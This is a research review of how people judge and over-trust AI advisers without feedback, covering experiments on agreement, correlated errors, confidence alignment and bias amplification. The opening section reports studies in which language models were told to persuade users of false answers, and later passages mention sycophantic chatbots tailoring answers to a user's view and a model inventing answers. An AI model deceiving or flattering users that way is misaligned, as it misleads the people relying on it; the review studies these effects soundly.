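The participants in the first three experiments were undergraduates at one American university, with an average age of about 21. They earned nothing extra for correct answers, and the conversations in Experiment 1 lasted little more than a minute on average. People with money or patients at stake might question an adviser more closely. People who use the same system for months also have more chances to notice when it contradicts itself or makes a mistake about something they know well.

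Greater knowledge may not be enough to protect people from wrong advice. In the first three experiments, participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it, though those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat more resistant. Only 3% of the expertise ratings were at the advanced level, so the finding on expertise is weak evidence about professionals.

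The adviser was also unusual because it was told to persuade users of false answers. Most assistants aren't told to lie, and they may back down when a user objects, which gives the user a clue that they are unreliable. The models in these experiments openly abandoned their position in only 4% of conversations. But GPT-4.5 gave up 54% of the time when it had to argue that a jar of sourdough starter was half full on day 5, given that the starter doubled every day and filled the jar on day 10. Other false answers were easier to defend, and there were no such retreats on 11 of the 30 questions.

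Everyday advisers are harder to judge in another way, because they are seldom wrong every time. Someone who knows a few reliable facts could notice an adviser that always gets them wrong sooner than one that sometimes does. Making an adviser less persuasive would make its errors easier to resist, but they would be harder to notice if they were rarer.

### When people can judge an adviser without being told

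Earlier research found that people can sometimes learn how good an adviser is without feedback. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), participants estimated the dates of historical events and then saw an adviser's estimate with a range around it. They came to distinguish better from worse advisers even when they did not learn the true dates.

Such estimates contain clues to how much the adviser knows. A range from 1100 to 2020 for the signing of the US Constitution shows that the adviser has little idea. An estimate of 1450 is absurd to anyone who knows roughly when the United States was founded, though 1778 might sound right to someone who half remembers the real date, 1787. A choice between two answers provides far fewer clues, especially on questions that half of people get wrong. A language model can also offer a fluent explanation for an answer that would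 look implausible on its own.

The two sets of experiments also differ in how much weight people gave to advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people gave it less weight than their own opinion, whereas most of the students in Experiments 1 and 2 abandoned their answer to the final question. In both, a bad record counted for more than a good one. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's study, advisers' reputations formed quickly and were easier to lose than to gain.

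In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), Pescetelli and Yeung examined another possible clue to an adviser's accuracy, which is whether the adviser confidently agrees with the person. Jones and colleagues largely removed this clue by having every adviser agree with two of the participant's confident answers and oppose two others. Participants therefore could not have told the always-right adviser from the always-wrong one by agreement alone. Their failure to tell them apart is partly a result of this design, and people might do better in ordinary use if they are usually right about the subjects they know.

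People still got some information from the arguments themselves. In the first conversations of Experiments 1 and 2, before the adviser had any record, it won 84% of disagreements when its answer was true and 57% when it was false. Across all four experiments, this gap grew with people's confidence in their own answer, from about 1 percentage point at a confidence rating of 50% to about 17 points at 90%. There was no such gap with one-line hints. To resist false answers more than true ones, people seem to have needed both some confidence in their own view and an argument they could find fault with.

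Yet resisting a false claim did not make participants warier of the adviser that made it. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, they sided with the always-wrong adviser in 53% of disagreements and with the always-right one in 83%. In the fifth, they sided with both equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

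Another possible reason is that the always-wrong adviser's record did not look bad to the people it had misled. It agreed with them on two questions and changed their minds on about one of the other two. If they kept their original answers whenever it agreed with them, their final answers matched its advice on about three of the four questions, compared with about 3.7 for the always-right adviser. Participants noticed some difference, rating how often the adviser was wrong at 4 out of 7 for the always-wrong one and 3 for the always-right one. But without the correct answers, they were judging each adviser partly by opinions it had helped to form.

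## Judging an AI by how often it agrees with the user

A claims handler who does not learn the outcomes can still compare the AI's recommendations with her own answers. If they match on claims she feels sure about, she may conclude that the AI is reliable. People could not identify the always-wrong adviser this way, partly because Jones and colleagues made every adviser agree and disagree with participants equally often. With most AI systems, agreement is better evidence of accuracy. How much better depends on how often the user is right and whether she and the AI make the same mistakes.

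### What an agreed answer is worth

If the handler and the AI are each right on 70% of a series of yes-or-no cases, some of their agreement comes from shared errors, because two wrong answers always match. The table compares independent errors with correlated errors, which the two tend to make on the same cases.

| Share of cases | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | 60% |
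| Only the handler right | 21% | 10% |
| Only the AI right | 21% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 9% | 20% |
| Handler and AI agree | 58% | 80% |
| Agreed answers that are right | 84% | 75% |

With independent errors, an agreed answer is right 0.49/0.58, or 84%, of the time, so the handler has good reason to become more confident when the AI agrees with her. With correlated errors, the AI agrees with her much more often, but an agreed answer is right only 0.60/0.80, or 75%, of the time. If she still expects 84%, she is overconfident by about 9 percentage points whenever they agree. An AI that copied her answers would always agree with her, but the agreed answers would be right only 70% of the time, the same as her answers alone.

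Agreement can also help her estimate how good the AI is. If she is right with probability h and the AI with probability m, and their errors are independent, they agree on a share of cases

A = hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)

Suppose a user and an AI answer the same yes-or-no questions and make errors independently. If the user is right half the time, they will agree on 50% of the questions however accurate the AI is, so she can't use agreement to judge it. If she is right 70% of the time, she will agree with an AI that is right 80% of the time on 62% of questions, and with one that is right 60% of the time on 54%, a difference that is hard to notice. On questions she gets right 95% of the time, the figures are 77% and 59%. She should therefore judge the AI mainly by the questions she knows best, provided she really does know them.

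### Learning an adviser's quality without feedback

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung proposed that people judge advisers in roughly this way, using an "agreement-in-confidence heuristic". Under this heuristic, people trust an adviser more when it agrees with them and less when it disagrees, and both effects are larger when they are sure of their own answer.

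Three experiments tested the idea. Participants briefly saw two boxes of dots, judged which held more, and rated their confidence. They then heard a virtual adviser's opinion and gave a final answer. The software adjusted the difficulty to keep participants right about 70% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone after each wrong final answer, and the other half did not.

In the first experiment, 46 people made 500 judgements each, with advice from four advisers whose errors were independent of the participants' errors. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Pescetelli and Yeung measured an adviser's influence by how far people's confidence moved after the advice. *Psychology of advisor choice*, a thesis chapter that builds on their model, justifies such measures on the grounds that people who want to do well should take more advice from more trustworthy advisers.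 The more accurate advisers had more influence even on people without feedback. Those people also tended to rate the more accurate advisers as more competent, but that difference could have been due to chance.

After each block of trials, everyone, including the group without feedback on each trial, saw what percentage of their final answers were right. People could use this to correct their view of their own accuracy, though not to work out which adviser was better. A claims handler may have no way to check their own accuracy. The experiment, with only 23 people in each group, was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit from feedback on each trial.

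The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy. One adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant on only 60% of trials, because it disagreed with most of the participant's mistakes. When it agreed, the shared answer was right about 92% of the time. Another adviser was right only 60% of the time but agreed on 80% of trials, because it repeated most of the participant's mistakes. When it agreed, the shared answer was right about 69% of the time, no better than the participant alone.

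People without feedback rated advisers who agreed with them more often as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on their ratings. Accuracy had a small effect on how much an adviser influenced their behaviour, but agreement had a larger one. With feedback, accuracy became the main influence on ratings, but agreeing still gave advisers an advantage.

In the third experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung gave three advisers the same accuracy and the same overall rate of agreement, and varied only when they agreed. The 25 people with feedback gave the highest ratings to the adviser who tended to agree with them when they were unsure. That adviser was the most informative, because people learn little from agreement when they already know they are right. The 23 people without feedback gave the highest ratings to the adviser who tended to agree when they were confident. That adviser's lead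 over the one who supported unsure answers was not statistically clear, but the difference between the two groups was.

### The same mistakes, and more trust

The advisers in those experiments appeared as photographs with recorded voices. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people judge an AI the same way. They showed 301 online workers information about real speed dates and asked them to predict whether one person wanted to see the other again. The workers made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and then made a final one. They never learned the outcomes.

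Lu and Yin chose the first 20 dates from those on which people in a pilot study had felt confident and mostly agreed. The majority answer was right for 14 of the 20. The researchers then set the model's predictions to match the majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the dates, depending on the group. The model was right on 14 dates in every group.

The model that always matched the majority therefore made the same six mistakes. The model that matched it on 40% of the dates made its six mistakes on other dates. Someone who always gave the majority answer would have been right on all eight dates where she agreed with the second model, but on only 14 of the 20 where she agreed with the first.

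Workers nevertheless thought the model that agreed with them most was more accurate, competent and reliable. They also relied on it more over the next ten dates, when all groups saw the same predictions. When the model contradicted their first answer, the high-agreement group switched to its answer more often than the low-agreement group, by about half a standard deviation. Agreement increased reliance whether the model was right or wrong.

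The last ten dates were also ones that people in the pilot study had felt unsure about. So workers had judged the model on cases that seemed easy and relied on it for cases that seemed hard, and an AI's accuracy may differ greatly between the two. A claims handler who sees the AI agree with her on a hundred routine claims has learned little about how well it detects a skilled forger.

In another experiment, Lu and Yin kept the overall rate of agreement similar and varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreement on confident answers reduced people's reliance on the model only if they had also been confident in most of the answers where they agreed with it. If they had been unsure of most of those answers, disagreement made no detectable difference. These people also seemed to think they were less accurate, so they may have blamed themselves for the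 disagreements. The evidence is weaker than in the first experiment because Lu and Yin excluded 94 of the 402 participants to make the groups' actual rates of agreement comparable, which could have made the groups differ in other ways.

### How overconfidence in oneself hides the AI's errors

A handler who knows how often she agrees with the AI can rearrange the formula for A to estimate the AI's accuracy:

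m = (A + h − 1)/(2h − 1)

In the correlated case in the table, she and the AI agree on 80% of claims. If she believes that she is right 90% of the time and that their errors are independent, she will estimate the AI's accuracy at 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%, when it is actually 70%. She will also expect the answers they agree on to be right about 98% of the time, when the true figure is 75%. She began overconfident in herself, and she is now also overconfident by 17.5 points in the AI and by about 23 points in the answers they agree on.

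If her errors and the AI's were independent, her overconfidence alone would lower her estimate of its accuracy. They would agree on 58% of claims, and she would put its accuracy at 60%, 10 points too low, because she would blame it for disagreements that she had caused. Lu and Yin warn that people who overrate themselves may rely too little on a good model for this reason. In the correlated case, shared mistakes raise agreement to 80%, and her inflated view of herself makes that number look plausible.

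If she knew that she was right only 70% of the time, the same formula would put the AI's accuracy at 0.5/0.4, or 125%. That is impossible, so the assumption of independent errors must be false. When errors are independent and she does better than chance, an AI cannot agree with her more often than she is right, because even a perfect AI would disagree with her whenever she made a mistake.

An insurer can use this to run an inexpensive check. It can have the handler judge a batch of old claims with known outcomes, without the AI, and then compare her accuracy with how often the AI agrees with her on similar claims. On the claims where she uses the AI, she has to record her own answer before seeing its recommendation, or the agreement will partly reflect its influence on her. If agreement is clearly higher than her accuracy, she and the AI share errors, or the system is adjusting its answers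 to suit her, as sycophantic chatbots do. A lower rate of agreement does not prove that their errors are independent. Lu and Yin also recommend practice on historical cases, so that people learn how good their own judgement is.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People and AI systems often make the same mistakes because they use the same information. *Correlation neglect* is the error of treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who adds a test result to an AI's recommendation without realising that the AI has already used that result.

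Double-counting evidence can reverse a correct decision. Suppose a claims handler starts with even odds that a claim is fraudulent. Taken alone, a document in the file would make fraud four times as likely as honesty, and her phone call with the customer would make honesty six times as likely as fraud. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds are 6 to 4 in favour of honesty, so the chance of fraud is 40% and she should pay. The AI has seen only the document, and it reports odds of 4 to 1 for fraud. If she treats this as new evidence, she multiplies the odds for fraud by four again and gets 16 to 6, a 73% chance of fraud. She then refuses the claim because she has counted the document twice.

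Amin and colleagues divide the effect of such advice into the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge and the harm done when she combines the advice badly with what she already knows. The advice makes her decisions worse when the harm exceeds the value. In their model, a person who ignores the overlap between her information and the AI's still benefits if that overlap is small. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one helps. With high overlap, the best choice is always either the person alone or the AI alone. Improving the AI does not necessarily reduce the overlap, because the redundant share of its information stays roughly constant if it keeps drawing on the same pool of sources.

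*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Ozdaglar, 2026), a second MIT paper, adds trust to the analysis. MIT announced it on 30 November 2026 in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026). The paper models a worker who may misjudge both how much her information overlaps with the AI's and how much to trust the AI. A more capable AI can then make her less accurate, because she counts the shared evidence twice. Trusting the AI too little can offset this mistake, so persuading her to trust it more could do harm unless she also learns about the overlap.

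The paper applied the model to ChatBench, a dataset of people answering questions with an AI's help. The AI raised their accuracy by 21 points, yet they gave its information only about a quarter of the weight that Bayes' rule requires. The paper found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would have done better alone, and that the right level of trust in it would recover about 2.6 points of the team's accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller model, the right level of trust would recover almost nothing. The 2.6 points appear to be calculated from the fitted model, not measured in a trial in which people changed how much they trusted the AI, although Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) reported them as an improvement in a test.

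These results concern accuracy and the use of advice, not stated confidence. But they show that the same person can both double-count and trust too little, so someone who mostly ignores an AI may still feel reassured without good reason when it agrees with her.

Agreement is most useful when the two sides know different things. If the handler works from her interviews and the AI from payment records, a false story that misleads one is less likely to mislead the other. Their agreement then justifies nearly as large an increase in confidence as it would if their judgments were independent.

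### What one accuracy figure changes

A modest amount of feedback can stop people from judging a model by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin repeated their first experiment with 466 new workers, but told them after the first 20 dates how often the model had been right. Groups differed in the model's accuracy on those dates (50% or 80%) and in how often it had matched the majority's answers (also 50% or 80%). Workers relied more on the model when its accuracy was higher, and past agreement no longer had a detectable overall effect on reliance.

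Workers who learned that the model was 80% accurate relied on it slightly more if it had often contradicted them, though this difference could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that these workers had begun to doubt themselves, which would be reasonable. If an AI is right in 80% of cases and disagrees with someone in half of all cases, she must be wrong in at least 30% of cases, because the AI is wrong in only 20%. She is therefore right in no more than 70%. If the AI disagrees with her in only 20% of cases, she might have been right every time. These limits hold whether or not their errors are independent.

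A single figure can mislead because it may come from too few cases or from easier cases than the user faces. The workers, for example, applied a score from dates that seemed easy to dates that seemed hard.

### Does confidence grow with every agreement?

Agreement could make overconfidence grow even without feedback on outcomes. The handler described earlier believes she is 90% accurate and agrees with the AI on 80% of claims. If she initially believes, correctly, that the AI is right 70% of the time, she expects to agree with it on 66% of claims. If she gives that expectation as much weight as 100 observed cases, her estimate of the AI's accuracy rises to 79% after 100 claims and 85% after 500. Her overconfidence in the AI then persists, with her estimate levelling off just below 87.5%, because she has come to expect about as much agreement as she sees.

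Her confidence could grow further if she and the AI agreed more often, for instance because she gradually learned to read files the way it does. She might take the closer match as a sign that both were improving, when she had only learned to overlook the same things as the AI.

The experiments do not show whether people follow this path. Lu and Yin compared groups that had seen different amounts of agreement, but did not track each person's confidence from case to case. Pescetelli and Yeung found no notable changes over time in their first experiment and pooled the data from all blocks. Participants in that experiment rated the advisers before it began and then only about every 100 trials, too seldom to show how trust changed from one agreement to the next.

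Trust did build up in Pescetelli and Yeung's computer simulations, where many agents exchanged opinions and adjusted their trust in one another. Agents with the same bias formed clusters, trusting each other more than they trusted outsiders, but only when feedback was missing. The agents were programmed to follow the agreement-in-confidence rule, so this result is a consequence of the rule and not a finding about people.

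The closest evidence from people is in Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment. Agreement from an adviser who usually agreed with participants raised their confidence in the final answer more than agreement from one who often disagreed. This extra confidence was unjustified when the adviser repeated participants' mistakes, because that adviser's agreement made an answer no more likely to be right.

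## Confidence taken over from the AI

Many AI systems state how sure they are, which can affect a claims handler's confidence more directly than the AI's agreement with her does. If her system reports that a claim is "82% likely to be fraud", that figure may influence how sure she is of her own judgement. When people share their confidence while making decisions together, their confidence levels tend to converge. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a person's confidence also moves towards an AI's.

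### Guessing incomes alone, with an AI, and alone again

In the study, 270 American adults predicted whether people in a census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight details about each person, such as age, occupation and weekly hours. They moved a slider towards one answer or the other, and its position showed their confidence, from 51% to 100%. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again.

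In the middle stage, the AI gave a prediction and a confidence figure for each case. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right on 32 of the 40 and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was almost perfectly calibrated. Participants were right about 64% of the time on their own. Half of them learned after each prediction whether it was right, and the other half saw only their overall accuracy when the experiment ended.

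The AI had one of three roles. As an adviser, it made a prediction and the participant then made the final decision. As a peer, it made the final decision if it was more confident than the participant. As the decision-maker, it always made the final decision while the participant watched. The role made no detectable difference to the results.

In all three roles, participants gave their own prediction and confidence before they saw the AI's. NUS Computing's *When AI Confidence Rubs Off on Us* (2025), a summary from the researchers' university, gives the opposite order. Because participants answered first, the AI's confidence in one case could affect their own only in later cases.

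Li and colleagues measured alignment by the gap

|C − 80.4%|

where C is a participant's average confidence in their own predictions during a stage. Someone who averages 70% has a gap of 10.4 points, and if their average rises to 75%, the gap shrinks to 5.4 points. The table shows how much the gap shrank compared with the first stage, in standard deviations.

| | With the AI | Alone again |
|---|---|---|
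| All participants | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Without feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| With feedback | 0.32 | 0.18 |

About 70% of the shift remained after the AI was removed. Feedback made the shift about 40% smaller while the AI was present and 55% smaller afterwards, and the shift that remained afterwards could have been due to chance. The shift was probably small in percentage points. Among participants with an AI adviser, the gap in the middle stage averaged about 8 points with a standard deviation of about 5, so half a standard deviation would be only a few points.

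### Imitation or inference?

Li and colleagues think people imitate the AI's confidence, but their experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. Nobody made all 120 predictions without an AI, so practice alone may have changed people's confidence. In the middle stage, 245 of the 270 participants were less confident than the AI, so a general rise in confidence would have looked like alignment with the AI. The researchers point out that some people who began more confident than the AI became less confident, but people with unusually high ratings in one stage tend to give more ordinary ones in the next, with or without an AI.

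Agreement could also have produced the shift. Participants with an AI adviser initially gave the same answer as the AI on 69% of cases, more often than they were right, which is a sign of shared errors. Suppose one participant believed the AI's stated accuracy of about 80% and assumed that its errors were independent of her own. Using the formula for agreement in the previous section, she would conclude that she was right on about 82% of cases. She would then be about as confident as the AI without imitating it, and overconfident by about 18 points.

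To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give different people AIs with different levels of confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes its participants as having worked with "high-confidence AI", but it had no comparison group that worked with a less confident AI.

Other studies varied how sure the AI seemed. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low, though the cases where the AI was unsure may also have been harder for people. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found, in an experiment with 304 people, that a moderately confident tone moved people towards the AI's position, while very confident wording could discourage them from changing sides. The experiment measured changes in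 belief rather than confidence in decisions, but it suggests that a more confident AI is not always more influential.

### Whose calibration improved

Participants' own accuracy did not change noticeably over the three stages, so any change in their confidence changed their calibration. Whether calibration improved depended on where their confidence started. The table gives the number of participants in each position during the middle stage, with an invented example for each.

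| Position | Participants | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, less sure than the AI | 201 | 64% | 70% to 75% | 6 to 11 points |
| Overconfident, surer than the AI | 25 | 64% | 90% to 85% | 26 to 21 points |
| Underconfident, less sure than the AI | 44 | 70% | 60% to 65% | −10 to −5 points |

Moving towards the AI's confidence worsened calibration for people in the first row, who were three-quarters of the sample, and improved it for people in the second. It also improved calibration at first for people in the third row, but the person in the example would become 10 points overconfident if she moved all the way to 80%. These counts describe people who had already begun working with the AI, so they do not show how many had become worse calibrated since the first stage.

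Confidence may also have become a poorer guide to who was good at the task. The correlation between participants' confidence and accuracy was already weak in the first stage, at 0.17, and fell to 0.06 in the second and 0.03 in the third. The decline is uncertain because each figure has a margin of error of about 0.12.

When the AI was an adviser, participants with poorer calibration tended to reach less accurate joint decisions (correlation −0.22). They rejected more of the AI's correct advice, though they also accepted less of its wrong advice. When the AI was a peer, the correlation was −0.43. In that setup, the joint decision was whichever answer was given with more confidence, so a participant's wrong answer could override the AI's correct one if the participant was overconfident. The researchers did not vary calibration directly, so poor calibration may not have caused the lower accuracy.

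Self-confidence tends to make people rely less on the AI. An exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found this pattern in 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 people. People switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had been least sure of their own and 36% of the time when they had been most sure.

When the AI was an adviser, participants' average confidence in their final decisions moved even closer to the AI's, to about 3 points from 80.4%, and 88% of those decisions matched the AI's prediction. This confidence may have been roughly justified. The joint decisions would have been right 73% of the time if participants had overruled the AI at random, and 80% of the time if half of their overrulings had been correct. For predictions participants made alone, 80% confidence would be about 16 points too high.

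Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) report that advice from language models improved people's accuracy but doubled their overconfidence, so their confidence must have risen more than their accuracy.

### When the AI supplies an answer to everything

The AI in the income experiment was usually right, but in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) deliberately used one that was almost always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They typed their own answers and could always say they didn't know. Some could get advice from StepFun's language model Step 3.5 Flash, and others had no AI.

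The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that the model would tend to invent an answer. If the model had usually been right, it would have been sensible for participants to follow it instead of saying "I don't know." After the first experiment, the researchers showed participants recorded answers from the model instead of querying it live.

When people were not paid for accuracy, those without the AI declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, while those with it declined between 1% and 6%. In the last three experiments combined, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it. People with the AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

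Most participants seem to have copied the AI. Two of the 18 recorded answers, a green turtle and a mainly white football kit, matched answers the researchers accepted as correct. Someone who always copied the AI would have been right on up to 11% of questions, close to what participants achieved.

Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence in only one experiment, with 812 people. Half of them earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know".

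| | "I don't know" | Correct | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, unpaid | 17.3% | 27.6% | 29.6% | 2.0 points |
| AI, unpaid | 1.4% | 10.0% | 75.9% | 65.9 points |
| No AI, paid | 21.1% | 33.4% | 37.7% | 4.3 points |
| AI, paid | 1.8% | 17.3% | 73.5% | 56.2 points |

According to the paper's abstract, confidence nearly doubled with the AI. This fits the paid groups, but in the unpaid groups confidence rose to more than two and a half times its level without AI.

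The overconfidence figures for people without the AI are approximate, because participants also rated their confidence after answering "I don't know", and it is unclear what those ratings mean. People with the AI gave too few such answers to affect their figures much.

These figures describe a starting level of overconfidence, not how it changes over time, because the experiments had only six questions and the paper reports averages over all of them. The 66-point figure also isn't typical of AI use, since the questions were picked to make the model fail. The researchers also tried the questions on three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often answered correctly, though none could name the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. No one has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when an AI is usually right.

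### Money made people more careful but hardly less confident

Payment raised accuracy among people with the AI in all three experiments that tested it, from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%. In the two experiments where people could choose whether to see the AI's advice, those with money at stake asked for it less often, for example on 4.9 questions instead of 5.4. In the third, the advice appeared automatically, and paid participants were still more accurate.

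Payment did less to restore "I don't know" answers. It made no clear difference in the experiment that measured confidence, where participants read the payment rule only once. In the two experiments that showed a reminder with every question, payment raised the share of "I don't know" answers among people with the AI from 2% to 8% and from 1% to 7%. Paid participants without the AI answered "I don't know" about 40% of the time in these experiments. The researchers found no evidence that the AI weakened the effect of payment on these answers, though they had expected it to.

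Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile only if a person was more than 50% likely to be right. People with the AI were on average 74% sure, so answering seemed worthwhile to them. But their results imply an average loss of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with 7 cents for people without the AI. The loss would be zero for someone who said "I don't know" every time.

### From confidence to checking

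People who take over an AI's confidence may check its later recommendations less, because they expect to find fewer errors. Suppose a claims handler needs ten minutes to check a recommendation. If she is 75% sure that each recommendation is correct, she expects to find one error in every four checks, which take 40 minutes. If she is 95% sure, she expects to find one in every 20 checks, which take 200 minutes.

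Suppose an AI makes 200 recommendations a week and gets 150 right. If the person using it checks 40 at random and each check reveals the truth, she will find and correct about 10 errors, so about 80% of her final decisions will be right. If she becomes more confident and checks only four, she will find and correct about one error, and about 75.5% will be right.

Her conclusion depends on how she counts the recommendations she didn't check. If she assumes they were all right, the AI's apparent accuracy rises from 95% to 99.5% when she cuts back on checking, so her confidence can grow while accuracy falls. If she counts only the recommendations she checked, she will still find that about a quarter are wrong. But with only four checks a week, she has a 32% chance of finding no errors in a given week.

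The experiments measured some parts of this process. Marcoccia and colleagues randomly assigned access to the AI, so their results show that access can raise confidence in the answer. Li and colleagues found a shift in confidence that lasted into later decisions without the AI, though they had no AI-free group for comparison. The shift was smaller when people had feedback, which fits the idea that undiscovered errors help keep confidence high.

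The link from higher confidence to less checking is an inference, because Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked for answers elsewhere, and Li and colleagues did not measure checking. The payment results suggest that confidence only partly explains why people check less. With money at stake, people asked for less advice and were more accurate, although they were almost as confident as unpaid participants. An insurer might get its staff to check more by making errors matter to them, even if their confidence stays the same.

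The full cycle has so far appeared mainly in models. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a computer simulation in which over-reliance ranged from about 2% on easy tasks to 38% on hard ones, and feedback then amplified or dampened it. These results depend on the simulation's rules, and people may behave differently.

### Do long experiments cause over-reliance?

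Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, measured how long people spent on each decision. Because checking takes time, this gives some indication of how much they checked. The study tested the objection that the over-reliance found in much of this research is partly a product of the laboratory. Experiments often ask people to make dozens of similar decisions in a row, and participants may get tired and start accepting whatever the AI suggests.

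In their experiment, 47 people read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options, with an AI's prediction above the text. The AI was wrong once in every block of five. Some participants did all 50 tasks in one session, and others did one block at a time with at least an hour between blocks. Half of each group also saw highlighted words that explained the prediction.

In the single session, the researchers estimated that about 47% of people accepted the AI's wrong prediction in the first block and 60% in the last. The time per task fell from about 24 seconds to 10. People may have checked less or become faster with practice.

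Short sessions did not reduce over-reliance, which they should have done if long sessions were the cause. Estimated over-reliance was higher in the short sessions, though a simpler comparison of participants' averages showed no clear difference. Over-reliance rose in the short sessions when people saw explanations, but fell slightly when they did not. Each combination of conditions had only about 12 people. Some participants complained about the number of sessions, so the short ones may have been tiring too. Zhang and colleagues left open whether over-reliance grew because of the study design or because people generally come to trust an AI more over time.

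Their estimates limit how much the length of the session can explain. Over-reliance averaged about 53% in the single session and was already 47% in the first five tasks, so fatigue over the session could account for only about 6 points of the average. Session length cannot explain the results of Marcoccia and colleagues either, since their participants answered only six questions. The objection is more serious for Li and colleagues, whose participants made 120 predictions.

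More over-reliance also doesn't necessarily mean more overconfidence. In the single session, overall agreement with the AI rose by about 7 to 11 points over the 50 tasks. Over-reliance rose by 13 points, but only on the one task in five where the AI was wrong, so it accounted for less than 3 points of that increase. The rest came from tasks where the AI was right, so the joint decisions probably became more accurate. Zhang and colleagues did not measure confidence, so we can't tell from their results whether it rose faster than accuracy.

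A long experiment may exaggerate the problem for people who use an AI only occasionally. But a claims handler who decides forty claims a day works under conditions much like those of the experiment's single session. If long series of decisions do make people less careful, the same effect would occur in her daily work.

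## Systems that return the user's own view

If an insurer has too few investigated claims to train an AI on, it may use its handlers' past decisions instead. The AI then learns their mistakes along with their skill, so when it agrees with a handler, it may only be repeating what she and her colleagues already thought. A chatbot can also repeat a handler's view within a single conversation if it fits its answers to the opinion she has just given. In both cases, she may mistake the agreement for independent support.

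### How training enlarged a slight bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) trained an AI on slightly biased human judgements and then had new people work with it. Fifty people first looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder and half happier, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these 5,000 answers classified 65% of 300 new sets as "more sad".

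The network enlarged the bias because people's answers were noisy, matching the true average only 63% of the time. A network that cannot predict individual answers well can still improve its score by favouring the more common one. Suppose the answers are random except that 53% of them are "sad". A network that always answers "sad" will match 53% of them, and no other strategy does better. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on labels like these, it answered "sad" every time. When they used correct labels and switched 3% of them to "sad", the network's bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

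Fifty new people then judged 150 sets alone and 300 with the network. For each of those 300, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change theirs. In a human-only chain, one group took the network's place by studying the original answers and judging new sets, and another group then saw its judgements. The table shows how often each answered "more sad".

| | Chain with the network | Human-only chain |
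|---|---|---|
| Original group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Network or people who learned from the original group | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New group, working alone | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New group, seeing the other answers | 56.3% | 51.5% |

Among people who worked with the network, the share of "sad" answers rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they had absorbed its bias and were not just copying it. In the original group, which practiced without an AI, the share fell from 56.7% in the first block to 51.9% in the rest.

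The human-only chain showed no detectable increase, but the people in it also had less bias to learn, because their human advisers leaned towards "sad" by only 5 points and the network leaned by 15. The result therefore does not prove that people resist bias from other people. People's beliefs about the source also mattered, as the share of "sad" answers rose less, from 50.5% to 55.3%, when the researchers presented the network as another person.

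Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the new group's answers, so their experiment does not show whether the bias keeps growing from one generation of AI to the next.

### More bias without more overconfidence

Glickman and Sharot do not mention telling participants whether answers were right, though they do not explicitly say that they withheld this feedback. Participants did see the AI's answer after each judgement, and they seem to have learned from it as they would from feedback.

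A second experiment shows that this can help or harm them. 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right, first alone and then with three algorithms. With an algorithm that was always correct, the average error of people's own estimates fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With one whose answers were about 25 points too high, people's own upward bias grew from 0.6 points to 2.7. In follow-up experiments with 50 people each, both effects grew over five blocks. Working with an accurate AI can therefore partly make up for missing feedback, but people pick up the errors of a biased one. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them about equally.

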